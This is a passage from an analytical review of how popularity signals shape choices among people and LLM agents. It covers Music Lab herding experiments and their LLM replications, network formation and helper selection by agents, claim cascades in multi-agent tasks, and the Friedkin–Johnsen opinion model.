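Music Lab showed signs that song rankings recovered from social influence over time. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each influence world into an earlier and a later half, and compared the ranking of songs in each half with their ranking in the independent world. The correlation rose in all eight worlds with the grid and in seven of eight with the ranked list. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the list. Random samples of independent choices reached 0.79 and 0.75 in the later half, so the recovery was nearly complete with the grid and well under way with the list. In the one exception, a song that did poorly elsewhere stayed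 ahead of the song that was most popular in all the other worlds.

He suggests that the counts themselves helped the recovery. The first visitors faced 48 unknown songs, tried a few, and often missed the best ones. Later visitors could use the counts to find songs that others had liked, which were increasingly the good ones. Hiding the counts would have removed the herding, but also this help.

In 2008, Salganik and Watts let accurate download counts build up in two Music Lab worlds and then reversed the ranking. The most popular song moved to the bottom of the list with the lowest count, the least popular moved to the top with the highest, and the songs in between traded places accordingly. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap put the worse song ahead. The false counts attracted downloads to the worse songs, but van de Rijt found that in all 20 pairs the better song then gained on the worse one.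 Even the best song, which people had to scroll down to find, beat the worst among later participants, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before the recovery was complete.

To observe a full recovery, van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people, who chose between two options on each of seven questions, on subjects such as wallpaper, music and fictional election candidates. Without visible counts, between 31 and 41 per cent chose the less popular option. He then gave that option a false lead of about 93 per cent, with more than 100 invented choices against fewer than ten. The first 100 people split about evenly, but later ones increasingly chose the option that had been more popular without counts. By the end, it had a majority on all seven questions.

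In another version, the worse option did lock in on two of the seven questions. The counts and the false lead were the same, but people could choose only between the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen A, the software recorded another A. When A has 93 per cent of the choices, both predecessors will have chosen it 86 per cent of the time, and only 13 per cent of people get to choose. If 40 per cent of those people pick A, it still receives about 92 per cent of the new choices and its lead barely shrinks, while if 55 per cent pick A, its lead grows.

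Van de Rijt concludes that an inferior option usually stays on top because people never encounter the alternatives, not because they can't resist following the crowd. A list of AI agents with popularity counts resembles his main experiment, while a search tool that returns only the most-used agents resembles the version that restricted which options people saw.

### Music Lab with LLM agents

Hashemi and colleagues used the structure of Music Lab with LLM agents instead of people. An AI music generator produced 48 new songs, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and then decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent acted. Where counts were visible, the agent saw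 them both when picking titles and when deciding what to recommend.

For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, with no counts and a random order of titles for each agent;
- eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, with counts and a random order;
- eight "strong influence" worlds of 720 agents each, with counts and the most recommended titles first.

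That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Five of the 13 models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

### Divergence and unpredictability

To measure how far a world strays from the independent one, the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p(i) × log[p(i) / p₀(i)]

where p(i) is song i's share of the recommendations in the influence world, p₀(i) is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all 48 songs. D is zero when the shares match exactly. If two songs would have equal shares without counts, but get 80 and 20 per cent with them, D is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or 0.19 with natural logarithms. The researchers first add half a recommendation to every song in both worlds, because a song with none in the independent world could make D infinite.

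Averaged over the models, divergence (D) was about nine times the human level when titles were listed in random order and about four times when they were listed by popularity. The second multiple is smaller because ranking the songs increased divergence by a larger factor among people than among LLMs. With the ranked list, D averaged 1.62 among non-reasoning models. For comparison, D would be about 1.6 if 48 songs were equally appealing and ten of them shared all the recommendations evenly.

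The ninefold gap probably overstates how much more the agents herd. Without counts, their recommendations were much more unequal than people's downloads, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.446 against 0.187. A more unequal starting point leaves more songs with tiny shares, and D rises sharply when one of those becomes popular. A song that goes from 0.1 to 10 per cent adds 0.46 to D, while one that goes from 1 to 10 per cent adds 0.23. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the agents' narrower tastes.

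Unpredictability does not have this problem, because it compares the influence worlds with one another. For each song, the researchers take the difference in its share between two worlds and average it over all 28 pairs of worlds:

u(i) = average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)| over all pairs of worlds j and k

The unpredictability of a population, U, is the average of u(i) over the 48 songs. It is always small, because the average song has a share of only about 2 per cent. Multiplying U by 24, half the number of songs, gives the fraction of recommendations that would have to go to different songs to make one world match another. For non-reasoning models with the ranked list, U was 0.0292, so that fraction was 70 per cent. For two random halves of those models' independent worlds, U was 0.0029 and the fraction was 7 per cent.

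The gap between LLM agents and people is smaller on this measure. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, while reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people. When the list was in random order, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people, but when it was ranked, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable.

### The first 30 agents and the missing recovery

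Hashemi and colleagues tested how much depended on the earliest choices by correlating each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents in the same world. They compared this with the correlation between a song's share in the influence worlds and its share in the independent world. The table shows both correlations for people, the two groups of models and three individual models.

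| Population | Random order: appeal | Random order: first 30 | Popularity order: appeal | Popularity order: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models (mean) | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Non-reasoning models (mean) | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
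| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

With the ranked list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later shares better than appeal did in all 13 models. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and that ranking bore little relation to the songs the same model preferred without counts. Among people, the first 30 participants' choices were the better predictor only with the ranked list.

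The early choices used in these correlations are not a sample of independent opinion, because only the first agent in a world saw no counts and the first 30 had already begun to follow one another. The human correlations also rest on much less data. People downloaded a little over one song each, so 30 of them produced about 35 to 40 downloads across 48 songs, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. Sparse data lowers a correlation, which may explain part of the low human figure of 0.316, but the correlation with the ranked list was 0.723 despite the sparse data.

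Hashemi and colleagues then applied van de Rijt's test of self-correction (citing a 2022 handbook version of his article). They confirmed that people's choices moved closer to independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. In the LLM populations, choices moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change was near zero with the ranked list.

However, a change near zero can mean different things. GPT-5's recommendations followed appeal closely overall, so there was less to correct, while Gemma 3 4B's needed a lot of correction and showed little sign of it. The test is also less informative when a few songs receive nearly all the recommendations, because most songs then have so few that their ranks depend largely on chance.

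### More capable models herd less

With random order, non-reasoning models diverged from their own independent judgement 2.4 times as far as reasoning models did. With the ranked list, they diverged 3.2 times as far. Models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results on agentic tasks, coding, general problems and science, tended to diverge less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 with the ranked list and −0.55 with random order, the latter just short of statistical significance. For unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline, the correlations with index score were −0.73 with the ranked list and −0.72 with random order.

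These correlations cannot show what makes a model resistant, because they cover only 13 models, which also differ in size, architecture and training. Reasoning alone does not seem to be enough. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model with a score of 19, followed appeal less closely than Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 24 without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 explicitly took the counts into account, mentioning the songs' popularity in its reasoning text in every log.

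Hashemi and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They expect that stronger models may herd less on a task this simple, but warn that harder tasks, conversation between agents and incentives to conform could increase herding. They also stress that resistance to herding did not guarantee self-correction. A resistant population is less likely to create an undeserved leader, but its later choices won't necessarily remove one that emerges anyway.

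### Popularity order and other checks

Listing the most recommended titles first made herding worse in most models. Average divergence rose by 65 per cent, with an increase in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unpredictability rose in every model except Gemini 3 Flash. The average correlation between popularity and independent appeal fell from 0.584 to 0.472.

The effect on inequality was less clear. The average Gini coefficient was 0.446 without counts, 0.706 with counts in random order and 0.794 with the ranked list, but the increase from random order to the ranked list occurred in only nine of 13 models and was not statistically significant. The Gini coefficient does not depend on which songs lead, so it can miss much of the effect of ranking.

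In the independent worlds, where titles were in random order, most models picked about equally often from all 48 positions, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred early ones. A preference for the top of the list therefore probably doesn't explain why ranking affected most of the agents. People preferred the top much more strongly, so part of their response to the ranked list was probably a response to position. The comparison may therefore understate how much more the agents responded to popularity itself.

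The check is not conclusive for LLM agents, because a model might favour the top songs only when told that the list is ranked by popularity. The instructions for the ranked list did state the order, which may have made popularity more salient. The researchers propose listing the least popular songs first to separate the effects of position and popularity. Position cannot explain the herding that occurred with random order, so shuffling a list, one possible remedy, would leave much of the effect in place.

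The main experiment set temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1.0 for non-reasoning models. At 0.7, their average divergence with the ranked list rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. The lower temperature may have turned a mild preference for popular songs into a more consistent one.

Letting agents examine 12 titles, a quarter of the catalogue, instead of four reduced divergence in all 13 models, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75. Different worlds still produced very different winners. Unpredictability fell less, from 0.0239 to 0.0201, so about 48 per cent of recommendations would still have had to move to make one world match another, down from 57 per cent.

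### From songs to agents

The experiment is good evidence that when LLM agents see how often others have recommended each option, early choices strongly affect which options lead hundreds of choices later. It does not show whether an AI agent with an early lead would keep it, because an agent differs from a song in ways that could strengthen or weaken the lead.

A song recommendation has no right answer, and the agents never learned whether theirs had pleased anyone. Someone who hires an AI agent usually gets a result, and when that result is easy to check, an agent's undeserved lead should not last as long as a hit song's. The experiment is most relevant when an agent picks an unknown helper from a list, and least relevant when it deals with the same helper repeatedly.

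Unlike a song, an agent with a memory may improve with the jobs it gets, which would help it keep its lead. But an agent can also become overloaded, forcing others to try its rivals, while a song can be recommended any number of times.

Each population consisted of copies of a single model that differed only in persona, so the agents in a world shared much the same tastes and the same tendency to follow counts. In Van de Rijt's account, recovery depends on people who go against the majority. A group that mixed GPT-5 with Gemma 3 4B would contain more agents likely to do so, and their choices would enter the counts that the others follow. A mixture might therefore correct itself better than its weaker members would alone, but Hashemi and colleagues did not test mixtures. Their results apply most directly to systems that run many copies of one model, like the groups that Venkatesh and Cui studied.

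The differences between the human and LLM experiments mainly affect the claim that LLM agents herd more than people. People heard music, while the agents read lyrics of about 150 words. People could stop after one song, and most listened to very few, but every agent had to pick four. People also downloaded songs for themselves, while the agents recommended them to others. Without counts, the agents' preferences were stable and quite unequal, which suggests that they could tell the songs apart by their lyrics and weren't just using the counts to break ties. Hashemi and colleagues call for a human experiment with the same materials and tasks. Until someone runs one, the figures of nine and four times are only a loose comparison between people and agents. The effect of the counts within each LLM population does not depend on that comparison.

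The short length of the runs limits the conclusion more. A world of 720 agents produces at most 2,880 recommendations, and in a run that short, a lead that fades slowly because β is just below 1 is hard to distinguish from one that will last. Hashemi and colleagues did not estimate β, and they note that correction might still occur in longer sequences. They also did not give any song a random head start, as the 2014 experimenters did with Kickstarter projects. A direct test would put several equally able agents on a board, give one of them a false count, and let other agents choose among them for long enough to see whether the lead shrinks.

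## How agents choose whom to consult and what to build on

LLM agents also follow popularity when they choose among other agents, most strongly when they know nothing else about the candidates. Popularity matters less once they can see a candidate's role, personality profile or work, and an agent may then lead because of how its developer described it. Similarly, when agents choose which earlier result to build on, they may pick one because many others are already working on it or because it is relevant.

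### Choosing by the number of connections

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, grew networks from four members to 1,500. For each newcomer, a model read a random list of 10 or 50 existing members and chose which to link to. When the list showed only how many connections each member had, the models mostly chose the members with the most. With lists of 50, the networks more closely resembled those produced by always choosing the best-connected members on the list, equivalent to an extremely high β, than those produced by proportional preferential attachment. All four models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, behaved similarly. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that the models may have followed the counts only because they had no other information.

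Even so, no member could dominate the network, because each newcomer saw a list of only a small part of it. As the network grows, any one member appears on a smaller fraction of the lists. If the oldest member gained a link every time it was listed, it would finish with an average of about 60 links with 10-name lists and about 220 with 50-name lists.

When the list also gave one social attribute for each member, such as age, religion or political orientation, newcomers often linked to members like themselves, even if better-connected members were on the list. Political and religious labels split the networks most sharply.

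Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, added 200 agents one at a time to an empty network and let each newcomer choose a connection after reading who was already linked to whom. Every model favoured well-connected agents. In the preprint, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) also report that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 tended to pick the single best-connected agent, which produces a star-shaped network, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 favoured well-connected agents less strongly. More capable models had herded less with songs, but those agents could read the lyrics and form their own opinions.

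They also estimated how much connections matter when agents know more about the candidates. They took data on real friendships, phone calls and company contacts, removed one contact from each person, and asked a model to choose a new contact for that person from a list of 5 or 15 candidates that included the one they had removed. The model saw the candidates' profiles and existing contacts. They then fitted the formula

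chance of choosing j ∝ (connections of j)^a × (similarity to j)^b × (contacts shared with j)^c

The exponent a corresponds to β, and similarity and shared contacts replace quality. The table lists the fitted values of a.

| Model | Three college friendship networks | Phone network | Company network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 to 0.34 | 0.54 | 1.38 |
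| GPT-4 | 0.18 to 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 to 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.38 | 1.04 |

A candidate with twice as many connections is about 1.3 times as likely to be chosen at an exponent of 0.4, and 2.6 times as likely at 1.38. The same model can therefore respond weakly to popularity in one setting and more than proportionally in another, so no single exponent β describes it. In the friendship networks, similarity usually mattered more than the number of connections. In the company network, the only profile information was whether someone was a manager, which may be why the number of connections mattered more there.

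These values are rough. Papachristou and Yuan rescaled the variables before fitting, so the exponents may not equal β exactly. The results for GPT-4o mini are identical in two of the three college networks even though the sample sizes differed, which suggests a copying error. The connection counts also came from real data, so agents may have chosen well-connected candidates for reasons the formula leaves out.

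Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's newcomers were joining a social network, and Papachristou and Yuan's example prompt is about choosing friends. Neither study had agents look for a competent helper. Someone who wants friends may reasonably prefer similar people, but an agent that needs a calculation checked has less reason to prefer a similar helper.

### Choosing by description

*Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents choose partners when they have no information about popularity. A host agent received a task and chose one of six partners. The instructions stated that all six had the same model, tools, knowledge, speed and cost, and the partners differed only in a two-sentence description of their personality. The researchers shuffled the partners' order and names for each trial and ran all trials on Claude Haiku 4.5.

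In 150 trials, hosts chose the conscientious partner 103 times, the open one 33 times and the neurotic one 14 times. They never chose the extraverted, agreeable or balanced partner. Their choices depended heavily on the task. They chose the open partner for every creative task and the conscientious one for 29 of 30 planning tasks.

No partner had a track record and no trial affected the next, so cumulative advantage had no effect. If agents in a marketplace advertised themselves in this way, a few of them would still get nearly all the work. In the earlier formula, β would be zero and the perceived differences in quality would be very large.

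### A network built by persuasion

In July 2026, Zhang and Krishnamurthy let agents of different types form a network while they worked on shared tasks. In their question-answering task, the evidence for each question came in five snippets and each agent held only one, so it needed the others. The network started with two agents of each of two types and no links. It then grew in steps:

1. A program called the administrator draws the kind of encounter. With probability 0.25, a new agent joins and approaches existing agents. With probability 0.25, a new agent joins and existing agents approach it. Otherwise, existing agents approach one another. A new agent is equally likely to be of either type.
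2. The administrator picks the existing agents that take part. It first draws a type, with a probability that rises with the type's prominence, meaning its share of past communication. It then draws an agent of that type at random.
3. The agent that makes the approach writes a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it.
4. The receiver reads the paragraph along with the sender's snippet, role and model name. It accepts or refuses, and if it accepts, it sets the connection weight by deciding how much text, how many further rounds and how much reasoning effort to grant.
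5. After three such approaches, the administrator rescales the weights so that every step adds the same total to the network.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe a testbed of 100 agents, but only half the steps add an agent, so a run of 100 steps at these settings ends with about 54 agents.

The agents receive no instruction to favour popular agents, but in step 2 the administrator presents candidates of the more prominent type more often. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge this and justify it as a model of limited visibility, since no agent can look at all the others. But a network grown this way would show some preferential attachment even if receivers granted weights at random. Measuring how much the agents themselves add would require a comparison run in which the administrator picks candidates without regard to prominence.

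The rule also applies only to types. Within a type, an agent that has attracted much communication is no more likely to be drawn than one that has attracted none, and the receiver does not see how well connected the sender is. If agent 7 from the task board joined this network and had a lucky start, its whole type would become more prominent, but it would gain no advantage over other agents of that type.

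### One equilibrium for each pair of types

To predict where such a network ends up, Zhang and Krishnamurthy follow one type's share of communication, sent and received. Let θ(t) be this share after t steps, and let F(θ) be the share of the next step's communication that the type can expect when its present share is θ. On average,

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + [F(θ(t)) − θ(t)] / (t + 1)

so the share rises when F(θ) is above θ and falls when it is below. Their theorem states that the share converges with probability 1 to a single value θ*, at which F(θ*) = θ*, wherever it starts.

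The theorem assumes that only one such value exists and that the share converges to it from every starting point. An appendix gives a condition that would guarantee this, but the default settings do not appear to meet it. At those settings, the average weight between any two types would have to stay below 0.625, but the rescaling in step 5 keeps the overall average at 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the equilibrium may still be unique.

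The long-run split of communication between the two types is unique in the simplest case, where receivers treat both types alike. In a quarter of the steps, the receiver is a newcomer who is equally likely to be of either type. In the rest, the administrator gives every agent a baseline weight, which makes about a fifth of the draw independent of past communication. So about 40 per cent of communication goes to a type chosen independently of the past (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2). For a type with 80 per cent of past communication, the expected share of the next step's is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 per cent, so its share falls towards one half.

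Early imbalances between types therefore fade unless something sustains them, such as receivers who keep granting more to one type. The study is thus evidence for an advantage of type rather than of an early start. However, the imbalances fade slowly. In the simplest case, they shrink roughly as t to the power −0.4, so about 40 per cent of an imbalance at step 10 remains at step 100, when the experiments end.

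The model describes the simulated networks fairly well. Zhang and Krishnamurthy fitted the average weights to the agents' decisions, then predicted the types' shares over 100 steps with an average error of about 10 per cent for two GPT models and 11 per cent for two Gemini models.

### Roles against models

When the types ran on different models, the type with the larger or newer model usually became central. This happened with GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B against Llama 3.1 8B, although the size of the gap varied with the task. Proprietary models also generally outranked open-weight ones from other companies.

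Assigned roles also affected how agents ranked. When all agents ran on the same model, Explainers outranked Verifiers, Proponents outranked Opponents in debates, and analysts described as comprehensive outranked those described as selective. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy then gave the lower-ranked roles the stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the Explainers, Proponents and comprehensive analysts still generally ranked higher. A sentence in the system prompt outweighed a difference between models, much as a personality description determined the choices of Wang and colleagues' hosts.

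This may be because the receivers were prompted to favour the agent they judge more reliable, considering how persuasive, representative and confident its pitch is. A model told to explain will probably write a more persuasive pitch than a model told to look for faults, regardless of what either model knows. The prompt also includes the sender's role and model name, so some receivers may have reacted to the words "Verifier" or "mini" without weighing the pitch. Hiding these labels would separate their effect from that of the pitch.

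The measure may also exaggerate the gap between roles. A type scores high on influence if it sends much more than it receives. An Explainer's job is mainly to send and a Verifier's is mainly to receive, so Explainers could score higher even if everyone valued the two roles equally. This problem matters less for the comparisons between models, where both types had the same job.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and let the agents communicate for five more rounds on 50 questions. Correct answers spread when the central agents were the reliable ones, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) spread when they were not.

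### Weakening an asymmetry

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also tested holding back the dominant type. Whenever an Explainer sent something to a Verifier, for instance, they subtracted a fixed amount from the connection's weight. They call this amount β, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement exponent. A larger subtraction made answers modestly more truthful in question answering and better in debates when networks were capability-misaligned, but made them worse when networks were capability-aligned.

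The subtraction can only weaken a connection, so the experiment does not test whether strengthening preferential attachment beyond its normal level helps an aligned network. The experiment also left the administrator's sampling rule in place. Unsurprisingly, Verifiers did better with less input from unreliable Explainers and worse with less input from reliable ones. An operator who knows which agents are reliable can send questions to them directly, but without that knowledge, the operator cannot tell whether to reduce the leaders' influence.

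One way to find out is to let the agents rate one another. In *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) used preferential attachment deliberately. They rewired a network according to the agents' evaluations of their neighbours, so that truthful agents would gain influence. They proved that, under certain conditions, a state in which all agents are truthful is stable against small disturbances, so the result does not cover a network that starts with many unreliable agents in central positions. The method also depends on agents being able to tell whether what their neighbours say is true, and the success of the Explainers gives reason to doubt that they can.

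### Settling on a helper too early

LLM agents can settle on the worse of two helpers even when they work with both repeatedly and could judge them by their results. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had an agent delegate 50 tasks in a row, choosing each time between two peers, A and B. A was the better peer. The researchers ran each model 30 times and compared it with a standard rule that favours the option with the best record but gives a bonus to options tried less often. The rule chose A most of the time and occasionally checked B. The LLM agents typically committed to one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it. In most runs A received either nearly all the tasks or nearly none, and in many runs the agent had settled on B.

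Suppose A succeeds in 80 per cent of tasks and B in 60 per cent, and an agent tries each once, then stays with whichever did better. B succeeds while A fails in 12 per cent of cases, and the two tie in 56 per cent. If the agent breaks ties at random, it ends up with B 40 per cent of the time. In those cases it never learns that A is better, because it stops trying A.

This is the clearest evidence so far that early luck can entrench a worse agent. It also gives less reason to expect that visible results will soon undo an undeserved lead, since results only help an agent that keeps trying the alternatives. But one agent's commitment does not by itself concentrate influence in a population. If a hundred agents each settle independently, some will choose A and others B, and A will probably still get more of the work. The agents are more likely to concentrate on B if they see one another's choices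 or pass on recommendations, because a few unlucky first trials can then determine what everyone chooses.

### Building on earlier claims

When agents share a task, they also choose which intermediate results to build on. In April 2026, Venkatesh and Cui published the largest study of these choices, covering about 98,000 runs and more than 1.5 million coordination events. In the main experiments, all agents used GPT-4o mini, and the tasks came from four benchmarks of question answering, reasoning, coding and planning.

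The basic unit is a claim, such as a proposed solution or a partial result. An agent can revise a claim, contradict it, merge it with others or delegate a subtask arising from it. Each of these actions is an event, and everything that descends from one original claim forms a cascade. Venkatesh and Cui modeled how agents choose among claims by using the reinforcement formula, with quality assumed equal and each claim's past events as the count. They estimated β from the logs by measuring how much more often agents returned to a claim as its activity grew than they would have if activity made no difference.

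Contributions became more concentrated as groups grew. According to the main text, the most active tenth of agents held up to 24 percentage points more than an equal share of 10 per cent. An appendix table puts their share in the largest groups at 29 per cent, or 19 points above equality, and Venkatesh and Cui do not explain the difference. In the same table, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.20 with 8 agents to 0.39 with 512.

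Chance alone would give the top tenth of agents more than 10 per cent of contributions, just as it raises the Gini coefficient. If contributions are distributed at random, the top tenth will hold about 20 per cent when agents average four each, and about 30 per cent when they average one. We therefore can't tell whether 29 per cent is more than chance would produce without knowing how much agents contributed on average. Chance could also explain part of the rise with group size, if agents in larger groups contributed less often.

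How the agents are connected explains some of the concentration. The top tenth held 17 per cent when agents communicated along a chain and 32 per cent when they formed a star around a central agent. But it also held 32 per cent in fully connected groups, where every agent could reach all the others. Differences in ability or position cannot explain that figure, because the agents in those groups had the same model, tools and access.

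That leaves several kinds of luck. An agent may have made a claim slightly before the others, or happened to produce a better answer than other, identical agents. It may also have been assigned a subtask that much of the other work depended on. In that case the agent became central by chance, but the claim would have been central whichever agent made it. Repeating one task many times would help to separate these explanations. If the same subtasks attracted the most work in every run while different agents held them, the structure of the task would be the cause. If different subtasks attracted the most work each time, early luck would be the better explanation.

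### Weak reinforcement and large cascades

Venkatesh and Cui attribute the concentration to preferential attachment, but the values of β in their appendix are small: 0.16 for GPT-4o mini, 0.15 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.13 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.07 for Qwen 2.5 7B. At 0.16, a claim with 100 past events is only about twice as likely to attract the next event as a claim with one. Among a fixed set of equally good claims, an early lead would halve each time total activity slightly more than doubled.

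These estimates pool all arrangements and tasks. Venkatesh and Cui report that reinforcement grew with group size, so β was probably higher in some conditions, but it would have to be about six times higher to reach 1, the level at which an early lead between equals can last. They also report a correlation of 0.97 between β and the top tenth's share. The four models' pooled figures give the same correlation, but these are only four data points, and the stronger models were higher on both measures.

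Large cascades can arise even when agents pick claims entirely at random (β = 0), because a larger cascade contains more claims to build on. If one cascade contains 20 claims and another contains 2, the larger one will receive ten times as much new work on average. If each new claim joins the cascade it builds on, the cascades behave like colours in a Pólya urn, and an early lead can last indefinitely. The agent whose claim started the larger cascade may then appear to belong to an elite, even though no agent considered how much activity its claim had attracted.

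Hiding how active each claim is would do little if agents aren't responding to that activity. Limiting how many branches can grow from one starting point would curb the growth of cascades more directly.

### Whether activity is influence

A claim can attract a lot of activity without persuading any other agent. Venkatesh and Cui count both contradictions and revisions towards a claim's activity, so a claim that everyone disputes can look as prominent as one that everyone adopts. Contradictions made up 21 per cent of events in cascades of median size and 34 per cent in the largest 1 per cent of cascades. A widely disputed claim has influence in the sense that it takes up other agents' time, but it may not affect the final answer.

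The figures for the top tenth of agents are based on how many claims each agent produced, so a prolific agent that the others ignore would still count as part of the elite. To measure influence in the stricter sense, a researcher could delete a claim, rerun the task from that point and see how much the outcome changes.

Task success peaked at moderate levels of activity, and 68 per cent of runs with very high activity failed. Too much activity around a few claims may have caused these failures, but this comparison alone does not show that, because difficult tasks probably produce both long disputes and wrong answers.

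### Busy or relevant

The estimates of β also don't show why busy claims attract work. Claims that many subtasks depend on would keep attracting work even if no agent noticed their activity, and this alone would produce a β above zero. The fitted values, though small, may therefore overstate the feedback. Giving randomly chosen claims a head start, in the form of false activity, would show whether activity itself attracts work.

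Experiments on what AI agents read come closer to such a test. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) reports that agents read a narrower range of scientific work when they saw what others had selected. Most of the narrowing was towards works that were popular in every community of agents, which suggests that seeing others' selections amplified a taste the agents already shared. But works that gained an early advantage in only one community kept it in later choices there, and a shared taste can't explain why communities differed. Both effects remained when the researchers equalised the number of selections that agents saw.

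Agents can also concentrate on the same work without watching one another. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tracked which papers eight models cited over 12 rounds, as the models' own papers came to outnumber the real ones. The models largely agreed on which real papers to cite, with a correlation of 0.68 between their citation rates. For generated papers the correlation was only 0.20, although citations to them were also concentrated. So a paper can lead because all the models prefer it or because one model does. If many copies of the same model were citing papers, either case would look like broad agreement.

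*Agora* (2026) describes a case in which agents quickly changed what they built on after seeing new information. Research agents recorded each contribution in a shared repository as a commit (a saved version linked to the work it extends). For five days, their search stayed concentrated on a few lines of work. The researchers then added displays showing how concentrated the search was and which branches had been neglected, and told eight of the agents to read these first. Within a day, agents began to explore a different kind of change. There was no comparison group, so the agents might have moved on without the displays. If the displays caused the shift, the agents had neglected those branches because they overlooked them, not because they judged them unpromising.

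### Merging as a remedy

Venkatesh and Cui identify too little merging as the main problem of large groups. Delegation and contradiction create new branches of reasoning, and merging brings them back together. Larger groups produced more branches but did not merge them at the same rate. Merges per event that expanded a cascade fell from 0.21 in small groups with short cascades to 0.07 in the largest cascades of 512 agents.

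Their remedy, Deficit-Triggered Integration, monitors each cascade separately. It uses a formula fitted to earlier runs to estimate how many merges a cascade of that length should have had, then subtracts the actual number. When the shortfall is more than one standard deviation above the average at the end of earlier cascades, the system collects the latest claim from each active branch. An agent then combines these into a single claim, noting where they agree and resolving what disagreements it can. All agents working on the cascade receive the result, and the count starts again.

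Task success rose in relative terms by between 2 per cent, for question answering in a chain, and 12 per cent, for planning in densely connected groups. GPT-4o mini succeeded in about 45 per cent of planning tasks overall, so a 12 per cent gain from that level would be about five percentage points. The gains were largest where merging had lagged furthest behind, which supports the diagnosis.

The remedy also reduced the share of work done by the most active agents, but this may not be why it helped. Each intervention added a round of synthesis and gave every agent in the cascade a summary of the work so far. Either change could improve results even if the same few agents remained dominant. The remedy may also create a new kind of influence, because the agent that writes the merged claim decides which positions the others carry forward.

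## Which agents sway a group discussion

An agent that others consult or build on has their attention but may not change their minds. When LLM agents argue over an answer, the more capable ones tend to gain influence. Agents that are confident, slow to concede or first to speak also tend to gain influence, whether or not they are right.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of how opinions change in a group. Let b_i(t) be agent i's belief after t rounds of discussion, expressed as the probability it gives to a certain answer. Its next belief is

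b_i(t + 1) = s_i × b_i(0) + (1 − s_i) × [a_i × b_i(t) + (1 − a_i) × Σ w_ij × b_j(t)]

The first term is the influence of the belief agent i held before the discussion, and s_i is the agent's stubbornness. The rest is split between the agent's current belief, with weight a_i, and an average of the other agents' current beliefs. In that average, w_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j, and these weights add up to 1.

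Suppose A initially gives answer X a probability of 0.9, while B and C each give it 0.3. A has a stubbornness of 0.5, and B and C each have 0.2. All three have a = 0.5 and give the other two equal weight. In the first round, A moves to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. B and C each move to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.42. If they continue, A settles at 0.78 and the others at 0.54, so B and C end up favouring X.

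Each final belief is a weighted average of the starting beliefs. A's weight in the group's final answer is the average final belief when A starts at 1 and the others start at 0. In that case A settles at 0.8 and the others at 0.4, which averages 0.53, so A has 53 per cent of the weight and B and C have 23 per cent each. B and C listen to A no more than to each other, so A's extra weight comes entirely from its stubbornness. If A were even slightly stubborn and the others were not stubborn at all, its weight would eventually reach 100 per cent.

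Unequal weights can make the group's estimate less reliable. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of that estimate, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights if the agents' initial errors are independent and equally large on average. The sum is 0.33 for three equal weights and 0.39 in the example, so the variance is 18 per cent higher in the example. A's extra weight helps only if A is better informed than the others.

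### Confidence, competence and stubbornness

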